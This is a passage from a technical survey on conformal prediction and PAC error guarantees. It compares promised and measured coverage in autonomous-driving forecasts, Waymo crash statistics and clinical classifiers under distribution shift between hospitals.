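(1 + ε) × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share of all cases in the true group)

If 20% of cases are truly unreliable, the audit model puts 5% of all cases in the wrong group, and ε is 10%, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable cases falls from 90% to 62.5%.

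Zhou and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of possible tumours. The old classifier came from one hospital, and a second hospital supplied 10% of the new images. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary recalibration fell well short of that on images where the old classifier was unreliable, and the audited versions did better with sets of similar size. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave unnecessarily large sets. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method depends on a good audit model, which can be hard to train from very few labels.

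### Adaptive conformal inference

If the data keep changing, any new calibration set soon becomes outdated. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error level after every case instead. The next level is

ε_next = ε_now + γ(ε − miss)

where miss is 1 if the set omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points.

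The bound on the average error follows by adding up these steps. Over T cases, the level changes in total by γ × (Tε − number of misses). It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the method returns every answer and cannot miss, and above 1 it returns an empty set and must miss. If the level starts at ε, and ε is at most 50%, the share of misses therefore differs from ε by at most

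(1 − ε + γ) / (γT)

For the values above, this is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and just under one point after 10,000. The bound holds for any data, including data that are dependent, drifting or chosen by an attacker.

However, a long-run error rate of 5% does not limit the probability of an error on the next case. A method that returned every possible answer for 19 cases and an empty set for the twentieth would also have that rate. The errors could also all fall on one group of patients. After six misses in a row, the level in the example drops below zero, and the method must return every possible answer for the next 14 cases.

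Adaptive conformal inference also needs the true label for every case. If labels arrive d cases late, then by the same argument the bound on the average error over T cases rises by d/T. With a delay of 500 cases, the bound over 10,000 cases rises from about 6% to about 11%.

On the three worst tasks in Lee's study, the method raised coverage by 47.5 to 71.8 percentage points, but the sets became very large. For the sales group, they contained about 340 to 410 of the 459 possible answers. Lee considers the result usable only for shipping conditions, where the sets still contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers.

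## Promised and measured error in autonomous driving

The detector and tracker tested on COCO and MOT17 stayed within their stated error limits, but a car also has to predict where other road users will go next. Most measurements of how often these predictions fail come from recorded traffic, where other drivers can't react to the car as they would on the road. These measurements count positions that fall outside a prediction set, but the failure that matters on the road is a crash.

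### Vehicle forecasts on nuScenes

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. A simple model took two seconds of each vehicle's motion and predicted its position six seconds later by holding its speed and heading constant. The score was the distance between the predicted and true positions, so the prediction set was a circle around the predicted position.

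Each of the 1,000 trials used a new random split, with 1,000 trajectories for calibration and the remaining 48,787 for measuring the error. Both ε and δ were set to 10%.

| Rule for the threshold | Average error | Calibrations with error within 10% | Radius after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 9.9% | 55.4% | 24.0 m |
| Exact binomial | 8.8% | 89.0% | 24.8 m |
| Hoeffding | 6.6% | 100% | 26.8 m |

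These results agree well with theory. The binomial rule permits 87 misses in 1,000 here, which implies an average error of 8.8% and failure in about 9% of calibrations. The measured failure rate was 11%, and chance could explain the difference from the permitted 10%. The ordinary threshold failed in almost half of the splits.

The PAC guarantee added only 0.8 m to the radius. The circles are large mainly because the forecasts are crude, with a median error of 9.4 m. A circle with a radius of 24.8 m covers about 1,900 square metres and, with lanes 3.5 m wide, extends seven lanes to either side. A planner that avoided the whole circle would often have no available path.

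Long and colleagues also tried adding a fixed distance to the ordinary threshold. Adding one metre kept the error within 10% in 92.9% of splits, with a radius of 24.9 m. But they chose that distance by hand, and a distance with a proven guarantee depends on properties of the error distribution that a developer rarely knows.

For one turning vehicle, the circle drawn at each time step grew in radius from about 1 m after half a second to about 27 m after six seconds. The circles contained the vehicle's true path, although the model had predicted that it would go straight. But Long and colleagues point out that each circle has its own 10% error level, so together the circles give no guarantee for the whole path.

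The random splits can also put vehicles from the same recording on both sides, so the experiment does not show how the threshold would perform on a new drive.

### From straight driving to turns

To test the effect of a real change in the data, Long and colleagues compared errors between cities and between manoeuvres. The distance that covers 90% of errors was almost the same in Boston (23.9 m) and Singapore (23.7 m), so a threshold from one city would work in the other. They explain that the model's error depends on how vehicles move rather than where they are. The result may not extend to a network that has learned local road layouts or traffic rules. Singapore drives on the left, for example, but a model that extends each vehicle's current motion in a straight line ignores this.

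The manoeuvre mattered much more. Calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones lowered coverage to 66.9%. The resulting 33.1% error was more than three times the 10% limit, and none of the 1,000 calibrations met that limit. Covering 90% of turning vehicles takes a radius of 29.7 m, compared with 20.2 m for vehicles going straight. Even calibrating on all vehicles together gives a radius of only 24.8 m, which is too small to keep the error on turning vehicles within 10%.

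Long and colleagues then enlarged the prediction sets to allow for a limited change in the errors. One allowance lets every error grow by a fixed distance. The other also lets a fixed share of cases change by any amount.

| Allowance for the change | Guarantee | Coverage of turning vehicles | Calibrations with error within 10% | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | marginal | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
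| 5 m and 5% of cases | marginal | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| 5 m and 5% of cases | PAC | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
| 8 m | PAC | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |

Coverage recovered, but the user has to supply the allowance, and Long and colleagues call estimating it from data an open problem. Their theorem requires that no percentile of the errors rise by more than the allowance, but they allowed 8 m and the 90th percentile rose by 9.5 m. The method still reached its target because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which added enough extra margin to make up the difference.

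### Pedestrian scenes with their own calibration data

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) reports that coverage held under distribution shift. The paper's network predicts several possible paths for each road user, with a box around each predicted position. Conformal calibration sets the size of the boxes. The guarantee is marginal, with ε at 10%.

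They tested it on ETH/UCY, a dataset of people walking through five outdoor scenes. For each scene in turn, they trained the network on the other four, then predicted 4.8 seconds of walking from 3.2 seconds of observation. Coverage on the unseen scenes ranged from 89.5% to 94.5% and averaged 90.9%.

However, they calibrated the threshold on half of the unseen scene's data and tested it on the other half, so we would expect about 90% coverage however badly the network predicted. To test transfer, they would have had to use a threshold from the four training scenes.

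The size of the sets varied much more than their coverage. Each set spans 24 coordinates, two for each of 12 time steps. If every set were a single box with equal sides, the sides would be about 6.8 m long in the ETH scene and 1.4 m in the ZARA2 scene. Some of this difference may arise because people's movements are harder to predict in some scenes than in others.

Zhang and Alanwar tested transfer once, on nuScenes, by calibrating on vehicles slower than 5 metres per second. Coverage was 89.7% on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on faster ones. They suggest that fast traffic is more predictable because it follows straighter paths. Coverage may also have been higher because the boxes grow with the network's uncertainty estimate, which was far higher for fast vehicles than for stationary ones.

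The shift happened to go in the safe direction, since the threshold for slow vehicles covered 99.8% of fast ones. A threshold that covers only 90% of fast vehicles must be stricter, so calibrating on fast vehicles and testing on slow ones would have given less than the 89.7% coverage that the slow vehicles' own threshold achieved.

Good coverage also does not ensure that forecasts remain useful in new places. Zhang and Alanwar applied their nuScenes network, without further training, to collision warnings on nuPlan, another driving dataset. It ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one only 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance, though it kept some ability to warn when the vehicles were close together. Recalibrating on nuPlan could restore coverage but would not improve this ranking.

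### When the car's plan changes the data

Other road users respond to how a car drives, so a safety margin calibrated on recordings can lose its guarantee once the car adopts it. Suppose a developer calibrates forecasts with a car that passes close to pedestrians, and the result calls for a margin of 2.5 m. To keep that margin, the car slows down earlier, and some pedestrians who used to wait now step into the road. Their behaviour no longer matches the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer holds.

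Collecting new data does not by itself solve the problem, because calibrating on that data changes the planner, which then changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circular dependency.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until the margins settle.

1. Run the car with its current margins, starting at zero, and record how everyone moves.
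2. Calibrate new margins on these runs.
3. Move the current margins most of the way towards the new ones.
4. Repeat until the margins barely change.

They prove that this converges to a single stable result if the product of two numbers is below 1. The first is an upper bound on how much road users' behaviour changes per metre of added margin, and the second is an upper bound on how much the calibrated margin changes per unit change in behaviour. If the product is 0.5, each full update at least halves the remaining distance to the stable result.

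The second number can exceed 1 for the distance Binny and Dixit use, which averages the change over all runs, although they argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose the forecast error is zero in 90% of runs and 10 m in the rest. If it rises to 10 m in another 1% of runs, the average change is only 0.1 m, but the margin needed to cover 90% of runs jumps from zero to 10 m. Long and colleagues prove the limit of 1 only for a stricter distance, based on the largest change in any single case.

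Binny and Dixit tested the method on small simulated vehicles whose paths crossed. In the two-vehicle test, ε was 15% and only one vehicle used calibrated margins. In the three-vehicle test, ε was 10% and all three vehicles used them. Both tests set δ at 1%.

| Method | Missed forecasts, two vehicles | Collisions, two vehicles | Missed forecasts, three vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
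| No margins | – | 43.0% | – | 35.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating only once made the margins far too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. It made the margins too narrow with three vehicles, and the error was four times its limit. Repeated calibration brought the error much closer to the target, and retraining the forecasting network in each round gave the highest share of successful runs in both tests, at 97%.

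The measured errors are not directly comparable with ε. Binny and Dixit calibrate on the largest error in each run, so ε limits the share of runs that contain any miss at a given forecast length. The table gives the share of individual forecasts that missed. If runs are about equally long, the share of runs with a miss is at least as high as the share in the table, and usually higher. Repeated calibration without retraining therefore probably exceeded the 10% limit with three vehicles, and the retrained version may have done so too.

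The margins also did not fully converge. They started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds of the repeated calibration with three vehicles. The condition on the product of the two numbers probably did not hold in that case.

Even when the margins converge, the guarantee applies only to the stable result, not to the rounds before it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* criticizes earlier work that relies on convergence for this reason. Its own method limits how much the scores can change when the planner changes and adds this amount to the threshold. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* similarly combines repeated planner updates with robust prediction sets to obtain a safety guarantee for each run.

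A simplified example shows how such an allowance works. Suppose the car used a margin of 2.5 m during calibration, and the calibrated threshold is 3 m. If each metre of extra margin can raise the forecast errors by at most 0.4 m, the new margin M must satisfy

M ≥ 3 + 0.4 (M − 2.5)

The smallest sufficient margin is about 3.3 m. If errors could rise by a full metre for each metre of margin, no margin would be large enough. The developer has to know in advance how much errors can rise per metre of margin, which depends on how people drive and walk.

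Rahaman and colleagues address changes from outside, such as denser traffic. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how road users' behaviour varies. A generative model produces artificial trajectories for the density that the car observes, and robust prediction sets allow for the difference between artificial and real trajectories. They report that their planner stayed safe under various shifts in a simulator. They treat other road users' movements as independent of the car's plan, so their method doesn't remove the circular dependency.

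The most direct solution is to finalise the driving system's behaviour and then calibrate the system as a whole. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) recommends this, using separate drives as the calibration units. The paper proves a guarantee for single planning decisions but claims none for continuous driving. Its safety check used an uncalibrated threshold in the continuous driving tests. In 50 simulated scenarios from 30 drives, most differences between driving with and without the check were small enough to be due to chance.

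### From missed forecasts to crashes

An error level of 10% applies to each forecast. The nuScenes forecasts use two positions per second. A car that renews its forecast at that rate makes 7,200 forecasts an hour for every vehicle it keeps in view, or 240 per mile at 30 miles per hour.

| Error per forecast | Misses per hour | Misses per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 24 |
| 1% | 72 | 2.4 |
| one in a million | 0.0072 | one in about 4,200 miles |

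These figures are for one nearby vehicle, so they grow in proportion to the number of vehicles nearby. Misses also cluster, because successive six-second forecasts overlap and one unexpected turn can make a dozen of them wrong.

Few misses lead to a crash. If m is the number of forecasts per mile and p the share that miss, then

crashes per mile = m × [ p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀ ]

where c₁ is the chance of a crash for each missed forecast and c₀ the chance for each correct one. A PAC guarantee limits only p. The value of c₁ depends on how much room the planner leaves, how quickly it corrects its forecast and whether the other driver brakes. A vehicle that turns away from the car may leave its prediction set without any danger. Crashes can also follow correct forecasts, for example if the car brakes too late or another driver runs into it at a red light.

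In Binny and Dixit's results, missed forecasts and collisions are only loosely connected. With three vehicles, the version calibrated once missed 40.4% of forecasts but led to collisions in only 2.3% of runs. With two vehicles, the retrained version missed fewer forecasts than the version without retraining. It collided in three of 200 runs instead of one, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

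The failure probability δ does not convert to a rate per mile. If a company calibrates one threshold and installs it in every car, an unlucky calibration set affects the whole fleet, and more driving does not average out the effect.

### RAND's 275 million miles

A developer can avoid these conversions by counting crashes directly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

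The figure follows from the zero-error formula that gives 59 calibration cases at 5%. Each mile counts as one case. The American fatality rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so ε is 0.0000000109, and δ is 5%:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

The choice of unit doesn't change the total distance. If each case is a ten-mile trip, ε is ten times as large and there are one tenth as many trips.

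The formula assumes that the miles are independent and equally risky, and that the driving system does not change. Strictly, a major software update restarts the mile count unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe.

Even a fleet much safer than human drivers would usually fail this test. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and would complete that distance without a fatality only about 22% of the time. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass 5% of the time, as intended. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

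### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo's taxis in the United States had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a difference of 357. Waymo made the comparison itself and counted crashes regardless of fault.

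If the 55 fewer crashes are 95% of the number expected for human drivers, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had about three. That is an estimated one crash per 90 million miles for Waymo, compared with one per 4.7 million for human drivers. The same calculation gives about 78 airbag crashes for Waymo and 435 for human drivers.

If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, three in 271 million miles imply with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per 35 million miles, which is about 87% below the human rate. This Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes a fixed system. Waymo's software and service areas have changed over the years, so the limit describes an average over its past driving and may not apply to the current version.

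The same method gives much weaker results for a single city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its Atlanta mileage, while its cars had none. With 1.2 crashes expected, human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. With no crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number for Waymo's cars is three, so the Atlanta data alone cannot rule out a rate two and a half times the human one.

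Waymo has now driven almost all of the 275 million miles that RAND's calculation requires. That calculation covers only deaths, whereas Waymo's headline figure also includes serious injuries, which are much more common. By the zero-error formula, about 14 million miles without a crash causing death or serious injury would be enough to show a rate below the human one. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it covers 14 million miles in less than a month but would need about 69 weeks to cover 275 million.

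No deployed fleet appears to publish a PAC bound for its detection or forecasting. Waymo publishes crash rates with 95% confidence intervals, but these rates do not measure how often its forecasts miss. They describe the whole system, including its planner, its routes and the reactions of other drivers. If its forecasts for one nearby vehicle missed 10% of the time, the fleet would have had about 6.5 billion misses over its 271 million miles, or 650 million if they missed 1% of the time. Either number is compatible with three serious crashes, because the chance that a miss leads to a crash is unknown.

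## Promised and measured error in healthcare

Hospitals often use models that others trained and calibrated on different patients. PAC-Wrap's test on thyroid records drew its calibration and test cases from the same pool, and Lee's COVID-19 study used business orders, so neither shows what happens when a threshold calibrated on one group of patients is used on another. Several clinical studies measure this, all using ordinary conformal thresholds with marginal guarantees. The PAC levels given here come from applying the binomial calculation to their sample sizes. When coverage fell short, either the new patients differed from the calibration patients, coverage was good on average but one group had high error, or the reference labels were themselves uncertain.

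### Kidney-disease models from Vellore to Boston

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) trained five standard classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease, with a target of 90% coverage. It split the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, into 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. It then applied the classifiers to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, using the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records.

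| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Answers per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain the collapse. With 60 cases, the ordinary threshold permits five misses and supports a PAC error level of 16.7% at δ = 5%, but the errors in Boston were above 75%. Small samples may explain the 80.3% for logistic regression in Vellore. Eniolade attributes that figure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the marginal guarantee holds for any score.

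The fall in the share of patients with kidney disease, from 62.5% in Vellore to 23.7% in Boston, does not by itself explain the failure, although Eniolade lists it first among the causes. The Vellore results imply that naive Bayes covered 37 of 38 patients with the disease and all 23 without it. If only the prevalence had changed, its coverage would have risen to about 99%. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives about 60%, far above its measured coverage of 23.7%.

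The inputs are a more likely cause. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. Kidney disease in Boston was also defined by a formula based on blood creatinine, which is one of the classifiers' inputs, so a classifier that used creatinine sensibly should have ranked patients well. Instead, the five classifiers ranked a patient with the disease above one without it only 48% to 58% of the time, after doing so every time in Vellore. Something probably went wrong when the measurements were converted from one hospital's format to the other's.

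Logistic regression returned exactly one answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share who had kidney disease. Answering "kidney disease" for everyone would have given the same accuracy. The model's prediction sets were as small as in Vellore, so their size would not have warned a doctor about the errors.

Eniolade calls the experiment a stress test and does not offer it as an estimate of performance in a real clinic. The demonstration data are meant for practicing with software, and only 23 of the 97 patients had kidney disease.

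### How prevalence alone breaks coverage

Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier for severe eye disease where 5% of patients have it. The prediction sets miss the true answer for 40% of patients with severe disease and 3% of the others. The average error is

5% × 40% + 95% × 3% = 4.85%

which is within a 5% limit. A specialist clinic then starts to use the classifier. It has the same camera, and severe disease looks the same there, but 18% of its patients have it. The error becomes

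18% × 40% + 82% × 3% = 9.7%

Each percentage point of prevalence adds 0.37 points to the error, so the classifier exceeds its error limit once prevalence passes 5.4%. Neither a PAC guarantee nor a larger calibration set from the original population would prevent this. At a screening centre where 1% of patients have severe disease, the error would drop to 3.4%, but the classifier would still miss 40% of the severe cases.

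Prevalence matters here only because the two error rates differ. Class-wise thresholds or label-shift methods can correct for it.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested a change in prevalence on tissue images with and without tumours from the CAMELYON17 collection. They calibrated on 1,000 images and resampled the test images to change the share of each class. Coverage matched its target on the original test images but fell below it after the resampling. They recommend resampling or weighting the calibration cases if a hospital knows its own disease frequencies, for instance from past patient records.

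### Images from other clinics

Prevalence and image quality often change together. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) studied photographs of the retina in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. Doctors grade these photographs from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The researchers trained networks on 2,930 images from APTOS, an Indian collection, and calibrated on 366 more. They tested on 366 APTOS images and on 455 from IDRiD, which came from a different Indian clinic. Severe disease (grade 3) made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of IDRiD.

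The table gives results for one network, EfficientNet-B0, with a target of 90%. The first rule includes every grade whose probability reaches a threshold. The second adds grades in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. The third starts with the most probable grade and adds only neighbouring ones, so a set can't skip a grade.

| Rule | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Grades per set, IDRiD | Coverage of severe disease, IDRiD |
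|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.4 | 30.2% |
| Summed probability | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.6 | 43.1% |
| Neighbouring grades | 94.0% | 76.6% | 1.9 | 71.0% |

With 366 independent cases, the ordinary threshold supports a PAC error level of about 12.5%, so an unlucky calibration set does not plausibly explain errors of 23% to 34%.

Requiring each set to contain only neighbouring grades helped with severe disease (grade 3) partly because grade 3 lies between two others, so any set that stretches from grade 2 to grade 4 must include it. Grade 4 is at the end of the scale and did not benefit (68.8% coverage, compared with 70.6% for summed probabilities). The sets were also larger. With a stronger network and a 95% target, this rule covered 94.5% of severe cases, but its sets contained an average of three of the five grades.

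Hasan and colleagues also tested a third type of network on 1,744 images from Messidor-2. With summed probabilities and a 90% target, average coverage fell from 92.0% on APTOS to 63.2%, although it varied widely between training runs. Changed disease frequencies can explain at most about half of this 29-percentage-point loss. If coverage within each grade stays the same, overall coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the two sets of grade frequencies, which is about 15 points if the APTOS test images have the same mix of grades as the training images. The rest must come from differences in the images or in how the graders assigned the labels. For IDRiD the distance is 26 points, so this calculation cannot separate the causes there.

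Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) had already found the same problem with data from many more sites in *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*. They used 108,230 mammograms from 33 sites to sort breasts into four density categories. They calibrated on about a tenth of these images and tested on another 30%, then on 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital. Calibrating on images from many sites did not make the threshold valid at the new hospital, where coverage fell further short of the 85%, 90% and 95% targets than it had in the first test, even though the prediction sets were larger.

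Correcting for a shift may also be insufficient. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* builds a model on one group of patients to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes, then tests it on another group. At a 95% target, the paper reports coverage of 78.0% to 85.3% for four conformal methods, including one that weights cases to correct for the shift. The sets contained 0.88 to 0.99 answers on average. All four methods exceeded an 80% target, but this is weak evidence that the guarantee held, since one of them had already reached 85.3% by giving a single answer for every patient.

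### Recalibration on local cases

Labelled cases from the new site can restore coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained their tumour classifier on data from three clinics and found that its coverage fell below the target at two others. After they recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics, coverage matched the target again.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar repair using 2,000 blood-cell images from an outside collection, half for calibration and half for testing. Coverage was 94.6% for a target of 95%, 90.2% for 90%, and 80.4% for 80%. If the images are independent, the threshold for the 90% target also supports a PAC guarantee of at most 11.6% error.

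As with the pedestrian scenes, the calibration and test images came from the same new source, so these successes do not show that a threshold set at one hospital will work at another. The prediction sets were also less specific. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the sets for the outside blood cells contained more than one cell type, compared with none for the original test images. Mehrtens and colleagues add that each new site needs its own labelled sample, which may be a heavy burden, and that the labels might be better used to improve the classifier.

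### Good coverage overall, poor coverage of deaths

Thresholds sometimes transfer between hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using first-day data on 106,488 admissions to 82 hospitals. It trains the models, calibrates the thresholds and tests the results in separate groups of hospitals, and repeats this for ten different splits. With gradient-boosted trees and a 90% target, coverage in the test hospitals averaged 89.5%.

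But only 16.1% of the patients who died had "death" in their prediction set. Fewer than 11% of all patients died, so a system that answered "survives" for everyone would have had more than 89% coverage and missed every death. The method used separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output, because hospitals differ in what they record. Neither group's guarantee limits the error among patients who die.

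Overall coverage barely reflects how the errors divide between deaths and survivors. You et al. multiplied the model's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, which raised coverage of deaths to 59.3% without changing the ranking of patients. Dividing the odds by four lowered coverage of deaths to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6% in every case.

The imbalance also makes overall coverage sensitive to changes in mortality. Coverage of survivors must be at least 89.5%, 73 percentage points above coverage of deaths. If mortality rose by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, overall coverage would fall by at least seven points.

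Averages can also hide failures at individual hospitals. You and colleagues give an artificial example with two equally large hospitals. One has 80% coverage for patients with a certain measurement and 100% for those without it, and the other has the opposite pattern. When the hospitals are pooled, both groups have exactly 90% coverage, although each hospital is ten points below that for one group. Something similar happened in the real data. With logistic regression, separate thresholds reduced the coverage error of the worse-covered group by 1.9 points when You and colleagues pooled the hospitals, but by only about 0.5 points on average within each hospital.

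This kind of gap can occur without a change of population. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a classifier for seven skin conditions on 500 images and tested it on more images from the same collection. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% overall coverage on a standard set of chest X-rays with two classes, with 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other.

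### When the reference labels are uncertain

Coverage is measured against recorded diagnoses, which may be wrong. If a share η of them is wrong, prediction sets that miss at most ε of the recorded diagnoses can miss up to ε + η of the true ones. With ε = 5% and η = 10%, the sets might cover only 85% of patients' true conditions. Wrong diagnoses also make the sets larger, since in this example the sets must contain at least half of the wrong diagnoses to miss no more than 5% of all recorded ones.

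For some tasks, experts don't agree on a correct answer. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) used image tiles from cervical smears collected at a hospital in rural Kenya. Each tile belonged to one of four classes: normal cells, low-grade changes, high-grade changes or artefacts. Four experts labelled all 438 test tiles. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

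Hagos and colleagues calibrated three networks on 1,441 tiles with three conformal methods. At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles and averaged 1.6 to 2.5 labels. Most of these results are good by the usual measure, but only 18% to 34% of the sets exactly matched the labels given by the four experts. On average, no expert had chosen 18% to 37% of the labels in a set. The 438 test tiles also came from only 25 slides, so the coverage figures are less certain than they would be with 438 independent tiles.

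This mismatch does not violate the guarantee, which covers only the majority label. A developer who wants the sets to reflect disagreement could calibrate on the label of one randomly chosen expert for each image. If the images are independent, the binomial rule then limits how often the set omits a randomly chosen expert's label. The sets could still include labels that no expert considers likely.

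Set size was not a reliable warning of unfamiliar images either. When Hagos and colleagues gave the three networks bone marrow images, which none had seen in training, the sets grew clearly for only one network.

Results from skin pathology are somewhat better. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes a tool that returns prediction sets for skin samples. When five pathologists split three to two, the set also contained the minority's label in 64.3% of the 56 cases.

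### What clinicians can do with a prediction set

A prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a doctor considers before settling on one. There is some evidence that such lists help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes experiments in which 600 paid participants gave 42,500 responses. Participants classified more accurately with conformal sets than with no help or with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. They were not consistently faster, possibly because reading a list takes effort.

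There is much less evidence from clinicians, and no published trial appears to have measured how prediction sets change treatment or patient outcomes. Hasan and colleagues did not compare their sets with doctors' decisions. Eniolade notes that nobody has tested how doctors and patients respond to ambiguous predictions in kidney care.

It is also unclear what a doctor should do with a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not determine the best way to act on one. A set containing both "benign" and "malignant" does not show whether the chance of cancer is 2% or 60%, and the decision to take a biopsy may depend on that number.

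Large sets are a particular problem when there are only two possible answers, because a doctor who gets both learns only that the model is uncertain. In a study by You and colleagues, calibrating separately for each outcome and level of predicted risk raised coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 90.8%, but the system then returned both "death" and "survives" for 63.7% of patients.

Mehrtens and colleagues show that a system's coverage is a poor guide to its usefulness. A system with two possible answers can reach 90% coverage by giving only the correct answer for 80% of patients, only the wrong answer for 10% and both answers for the rest. It can also reach 90% by giving both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for 10%, in which case it is wrong whenever it gives a single answer.

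Some hospitals may want to act only on sets with one answer and refer the other cases to a specialist. The coverage guarantee does not apply to the selected cases alone. When Lu and colleagues removed the mammograms whose sets contained all four categories, agreement between the model and radiologists rose from 0.61 to 0.72 on the kappa scale. But this discarded 56% of the predictions, and coverage of the remainder was seven percentage points below the 95% target.

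Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for this purpose. The system gives its top answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Calibration on labelled cases ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among those answers stays within a set limit. This is a PAC guarantee on the cases the doctor acts on. However, a very strict threshold leaves few calibration cases above it, so the accuracy the developer can certify eventually falls.

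### Approval and local validation

No clinical product in routine use appears to advertise a PAC guarantee on its prediction sets. The skin pathology tool is labeled "For Research Use Only", and its developers say real-world deployments are needed to learn how the sets affect pathologists' work.

Regulators have concentrated on how manufacturers validate and update their models. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer can describe future changes to a device, such as retraining or recalibration, and the tests that each change must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use data suited to the setting where the system will operate, declare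 its accuracy and monitor it after sale. Neither document prescribes prediction sets, a coverage level or a minimum number of local cases.

A hospital can still check coverage on its own patients. Eniolade's proposed deployment checklist requires at least 90% measured coverage on outside patients, but in a small sample that is weak evidence that true coverage is at least 90%. To show this with 95% confidence, a hospital with 97 independent local patients could accept at most four misses (95.9% measured coverage).

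The same labelled patients can help identify the cause of a failure. If overall coverage has fallen but coverage within each diagnosis matches the original figures, the mix of diagnoses has changed, and reweighting or class-wise thresholds may be enough. If coverage within a diagnosis has fallen, the patients, the equipment or the recorded measurements probably differ, and the hospital needs new calibration data or a better model. A different labelling standard would produce the same pattern, so the hospital should first ask a second expert to label some of the missed cases.
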